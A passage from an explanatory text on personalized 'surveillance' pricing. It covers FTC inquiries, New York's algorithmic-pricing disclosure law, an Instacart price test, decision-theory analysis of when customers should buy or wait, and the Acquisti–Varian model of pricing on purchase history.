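Shops already have the kind of records of people's choices that auditors need to detect steering. In personalized pricing, which critics call surveillance pricing, a seller uses personal data to estimate how much someone will pay and sets their price accordingly. If the seller makes one forecast and never deals with the customer again, the three theories can disagree about whether the customer should pay. If the seller keeps making forecasts, today's purchase affects later prices, and CDT, like the other two theories, takes that into account.

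### Evidence that sellers use such forecasts

In July 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered eight companies to explain the pricing tools they sell to other businesses. The FTC's *Surveillance Pricing 6(b) Study* (2025) gives early findings from six of them, including Mastercard and McKinsey. The six had at least 250 clients, such as grocery stores and clothes shops. Some of the tools could record a shopper's location, purchases and mouse movements, and link one person's behaviour across several devices. Several vendors said their tools increased revenue by 2% to 5%.

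Companies sell tools that can personalize prices, but the FTC study doesn't establish how many shops use them for that. Some tools only set prices for whole stores or choose who gets a coupon. The staff's examples were hypothetical, such as a pharmacy that leaves regular buyers out of a promotion because it expects them to buy anyway. Some vendors objected to the FTC's description of their products. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) complained that the agency had rushed out the findings after a couple of months of collecting documents.

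Ferguson now chairs the FTC, and its *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) still describes the extent of the practice as "not well understood" and its effects on consumers as unclear. The agency's *Personalized Pricing and Compensation Inquiry* (2026) may resolve some of this uncertainty. It began in October, when the FTC ordered nine companies, including Delta, Uber and Walmart, to reveal how they set prices.

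It is hard to prove that a company used personal data to set a price, as a test of the grocery delivery service Instacart shows. According to James (2026), in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*, consumer groups recruited 437 volunteers to shop for identical baskets at the same time, and analysed 193 of their submissions. About three quarters of the items had more than one price, and some prices differed by as much as 23%. But Instacart said it had assigned prices to shoppers at random, and the test did not show that personal data caused the differences.

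New York State requires sellers to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. The law took effect on November 10, 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Law Requiring Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Goes Into Effect* (2025). Under the text in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 349-A*, the seller must display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". Insurers and financial institutions are exempt, as are discounts for existing subscribers.

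The law firm Proskauer suggests that users of food delivery apps may already have seen this notice. That is some evidence that companies personalize prices, although a cautious company might display the notice without being sure that the law requires it. Customers also can't tell from the wording whether the data raised or lowered the price.

### A price from a single forecast

Suppose a seller charges $9 to people it expects to pay that much and $4 to everyone else. A customer who values the good at $10 sees a price of $9 and will never deal with this seller again, whether or not they buy. As in the Carnegie Mellon stories about job offers and phone plans, the seller has already acted on its forecast. CDT recommends buying because it leaves the customer $1 better off than refusing. EDT also recommends buying, because the customer can already see the price, so refusing would not be evidence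 of a lower one.

FDT may recommend refusing, as it does with blackmail. Let r be the seller's accuracy, and suppose that the forecast comes from a model of how the customer decides. Someone who would pay $9 gains $1 with a probability of r and $6 otherwise. Someone who would refuse gains $6 with a probability of r and nothing otherwise. Refusing is the better policy when

6r > r + 6(1 − r)

which requires r to be above 6/11, or about 55%. This is far below the 91% in the blackmail example, because a refuser whom the seller misjudges only misses a $1 gain.

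As with blackmail, FDT recommends paying if the forecast is based only on the customer's postcode. A forecast based on purchase history is different because the history records earlier choices that came from the customer's own way of deciding.

### When today's purchase affects tomorrow's price

Now suppose the customer will want the good twice, and values it at $10 each time. The first price is $6. The second price is $9 for people who bought the first time and $4 for people who waited. The customer's gains are:

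- Buying twice: ($10 − $6) + ($10 − $9) = $5
- Waiting: $0 + ($10 − $4) = $6

The first purchase is worth $4 on its own, but it also causes the second price to rise by $5. CDT therefore recommends waiting, and so do EDT and FDT.

More generally, let v be the value of the good, p the first price, B the later price for buyers and W the later price for people who waited. If v is at least B, waiting is better when

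B − W > v − p

In the example, 5 is greater than 4. Someone who values the good at $12 would gain $6 from the first purchase, so they should buy both times.

The seller may also fail to connect the two visits. If it recognises an earlier buyer with probability k and otherwise offers them a price of $4, buying both times is worth 10 − 5k dollars on average. Waiting is then better only if k is above 80%.

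The theories agree only while the customer can still influence later prices. At the last purchase, the customer again faces the problem with a single forecast. CDT and EDT recommend paying any price up to $10, while FDT may recommend refusing some of those prices.

### Why a seller may not gain from tracking

A seller whose customers wait in this way might do better to ignore their histories. *Conditioning Prices on Purchase History* (Acquisti and Varian, 2001) examines this with a model of a monopolist whose website recognises returning customers by a cookie, a small file stored in their browser. The seller commits to its prices in advance, like the leader in the games about threats. Supplying the good costs the seller nothing, and each customer can buy twice.

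Suppose a seller offers a product to each customer twice, and half the customers value each purchase at $10 while the other half value it at $4. If customers consider only the current price, the seller can charge everyone $10 the first time, then charge $10 again to those who bought and $4 to those who didn't. The seller earns $20 from each high-value customer and $4 from each low-value one, an average of $12. Charging everyone $10 both times would earn an average of $10, and charging $4 both times would earn $8.

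Sophisticated customers realize that they will get a lower price if they wait. A high-value customer gains $6 by waiting, so the seller can charge them at most $14 for two purchases. The seller then earns $14 from half its customers and $4 from the rest, an average of $9 per customer, which is less than it would earn by charging everyone $10.

This is not an accident of the numbers. Let H and L be the high and low values, and π the share of customers with the high value. The average revenues per customer are:

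- Always charging H: 2πH
- Always charging L: 2L
- Using purchase history: π(H + L) + (1 − π)L = πH + L

The third figure is halfway between the other two, so it can never be higher than both. Acquisti and Varian conclude that a seller who can commit to its prices should never base them on purchase history if every customer is sophisticated and values each purchase equally. Companies had spent many millions of dollars on tracking systems, so Acquisti and Varian found this result disconcerting and looked for assumptions that might be wrong.

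### Customers who don't look ahead

One possibility is that many customers are short-sighted. In the example with equal numbers of high-value and low-value customers, tracking is profitable if more than three quarters of each group consider only today's price. These customers aren't necessarily naive, since Acquisti and Varian note that they may find it too much trouble to delete cookies.

Short-sighted customers can leave other customers worse off. Suppose only 30% of customers value the good at $10. Without tracking, the seller earns more by charging $4 than by charging $10, so high-value customers gain $12 over two purchases. But if more than five sixths of customers are short-sighted, the seller earns more by tracking purchases and charging $10 at first. A high-value customer who waits then gains only $6, and one who doesn't wait gains nothing. If more than a sixth of customers look ahead,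 tracking is unprofitable, and even short-sighted customers pay $4.

### Services for returning customers

Tracking can also be profitable when it lets the seller offer something that some customers value more than others, such as one-click checkout. Suppose half the customers value the first purchase at $7 and the second, with this service, at $10. The others value each purchase at $4 and don't care about the service. The seller can charge $4 for one purchase and $14 for two, earning an average of $9 across all customers. That average would be at most $8.50 if the seller sold only to high-value customers, and $8 if it sold two units to everybody.

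Without the service, the seller would earn the most by charging $4 each time, and high-value customers would gain $6 over two purchases. With it, they gain only $3, so they are worse off despite the better service. If both groups valued the service equally, tracking would again be unprofitable.

### Sellers who can't commit to their prices

A seller that can change its prices will want to charge $10 to anyone whose first purchase showed they would pay that much. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Acquisti and Varian explain that buyers then want to randomize their purchases to hide how much they value the good.

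The earlier example shows why. Equal numbers of customers have values of $10 and $4, and the first price is $6. If every high-value customer bought, the seller would know that everyone else had the low value and would offer them a price of $4, so a high-value customer would do better to wait. If every high-value customer waited, they would make up half of those who waited, and the seller would charge $10.

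The two sides are in balance if a third of high-value customers buy at first. Two fifths of the people who wait then have the high value, so the seller earns the same from them at $4 as at $10. If it charges $4 two thirds of the time, a high-value customer gains an average of $4 whether they buy early or wait, so no individual benefits from choosing at random. The uncertainty protects a high-value customer only because enough others also wait.

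### Changing behaviour to change a score

Waiting for a lower price is an example of strategic classification, in which people know that a model will score them and spend effort or money to change what it measures and get a better result. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) gives the examples of students who take preparatory courses for college admission, job seekers who tailor their résumés to hiring algorithms, and people who change their financial habits to improve their credit scores. Under CDT, these changes can affect the result only if people make them before the model scores them.

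Suppose a bank lends to anyone with a score of at least 700. A loan is worth $200 to an applicant, and raising their score costs them $10 a point. Anyone who starts with at least 680 will find it worthwhile to reach 700. A bank that expects this can raise its threshold to 720. The method in *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) similarly builds people's likely responses into a model's training.

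But an applicant who had 700 all along now has to spend $200 to qualify for a loan they could previously have got without spending anything to raise their score. Someone else with 700 who has to pay $20 a point can afford only ten points, so the bank turns them away. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) cites earlier research which found that making a classifier resistant to manipulation can burden people unequally.

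Whether the bank should resist these changes depends on whether they are genuine. Early models assumed that people only fool the classifier. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) argues that this is rarely true, because actions that change a prediction can also change the outcome. Paying off a debt, for example, may both raise a borrower's score and make them more likely to repay the next loan. The customer who waits for a price of $4 is only fooling the seller, since they still value the good at $10. A customer who learns to do without the product really is willing to pay less, but the seller has no reason to welcome the change.

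### What customers can do alone

The options open to the customer with two purchases can be compared directly, if the prices stay the same and the seller charges $6 to anyone it doesn't recognise:

| What the customer does | Total gain |
|---|---|
| Buys openly both times | $5 |
| Buys at $6, then refuses to pay more than that | $4 |
| Tosses a coin to decide whether to buy the first time | $5.50 on average |
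| Waits, then buys at $4 | $6 |
| Buys anonymously both times | $8, minus the cost of staying anonymous |

A customer who waits gives up the first purchase, which may be impossible if it is medicine or a ride home. Anonymity is better than waiting here if it costs less than $2. The FTC mentions private browsing and virtual private networks, which can hide a shopper's location. *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) describes a reporter who changed a browser's location and found lower prices for the same New York hotel rooms. But anonymous customers lose loyalty discounts and services that depend on their history. Anonymity also doesn't help much with a seller that needs a name and address for delivery.

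A fixed spending rule is a form of precommitment, and it benefits the customer only if the seller notices and responds. Refusing the second purchase costs the customer $1. If the seller then charges $6 instead of $9 for a third purchase, the customer saves $3. Erratic buying is worse than waiting, because the customer sometimes buys when it would have been better not to. It might work better, though, with a shop like the FTC's hypothetical pharmacy, which keeps its discounts for people who don't buy regularly.

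### What takes a group or a law

A shopper acting alone can't find out what other people are paying. The Instacart volunteers found out by comparing prices at the same moment. Their work also benefited other customers. James reports that Instacart later stopped offering the technology that had shown different customers different prices at the same time at Target and Costco.

Disclosure laws require sellers to provide notices, but customers still have to read them and go elsewhere to avoid a personalized price. The FTC's proposed policy would require a more detailed notice than New York's, including the basis for the price and the types of data behind it. But one of the FTC's examples is a ride company that charges more to someone who seems to have a medical emergency, and that person can't shop around even with a detailed notice. The FTC says it has no authority to ban personalized pricing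 in all circumstances.

Smalley lists bans on surveillance pricing in New Jersey, Connecticut, Maryland and Seattle. According to *New York City's surveillance pricing ban bill and the FTC's draft policy* (2026), the New York City Council passed a ban on November 12, 2026, and two days later it was still awaiting the mayor's signature. Under the bill, shoppers could ask a business what personal data it had considered in setting a price. Loyalty schemes that people choose to join could still base rewards on past purchases, so the bill seems to allow some pricing based on purchase history.

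A ban can also leave some customers or sellers worse off. According to the FTC's summary of the limited economic research, personalized pricing probably raises profits and benefits some customers at the expense of others, and customers are less likely to benefit as the methods become more sophisticated. In Acquisti and Varian's model, the effect of a ban depends on how many customers have the high value. Suppose all customers are short-sighted. If half value the good at $10, a seller that can't track them will charge everyone $10. The ban then costs the seller an average of $2 per customer and helps nobody, while low-value customers go without the good. If only 30% have the high value, the seller will charge everyone $4. Each high-value customer then gains $12, and the seller loses an average of 80 cents per customer.
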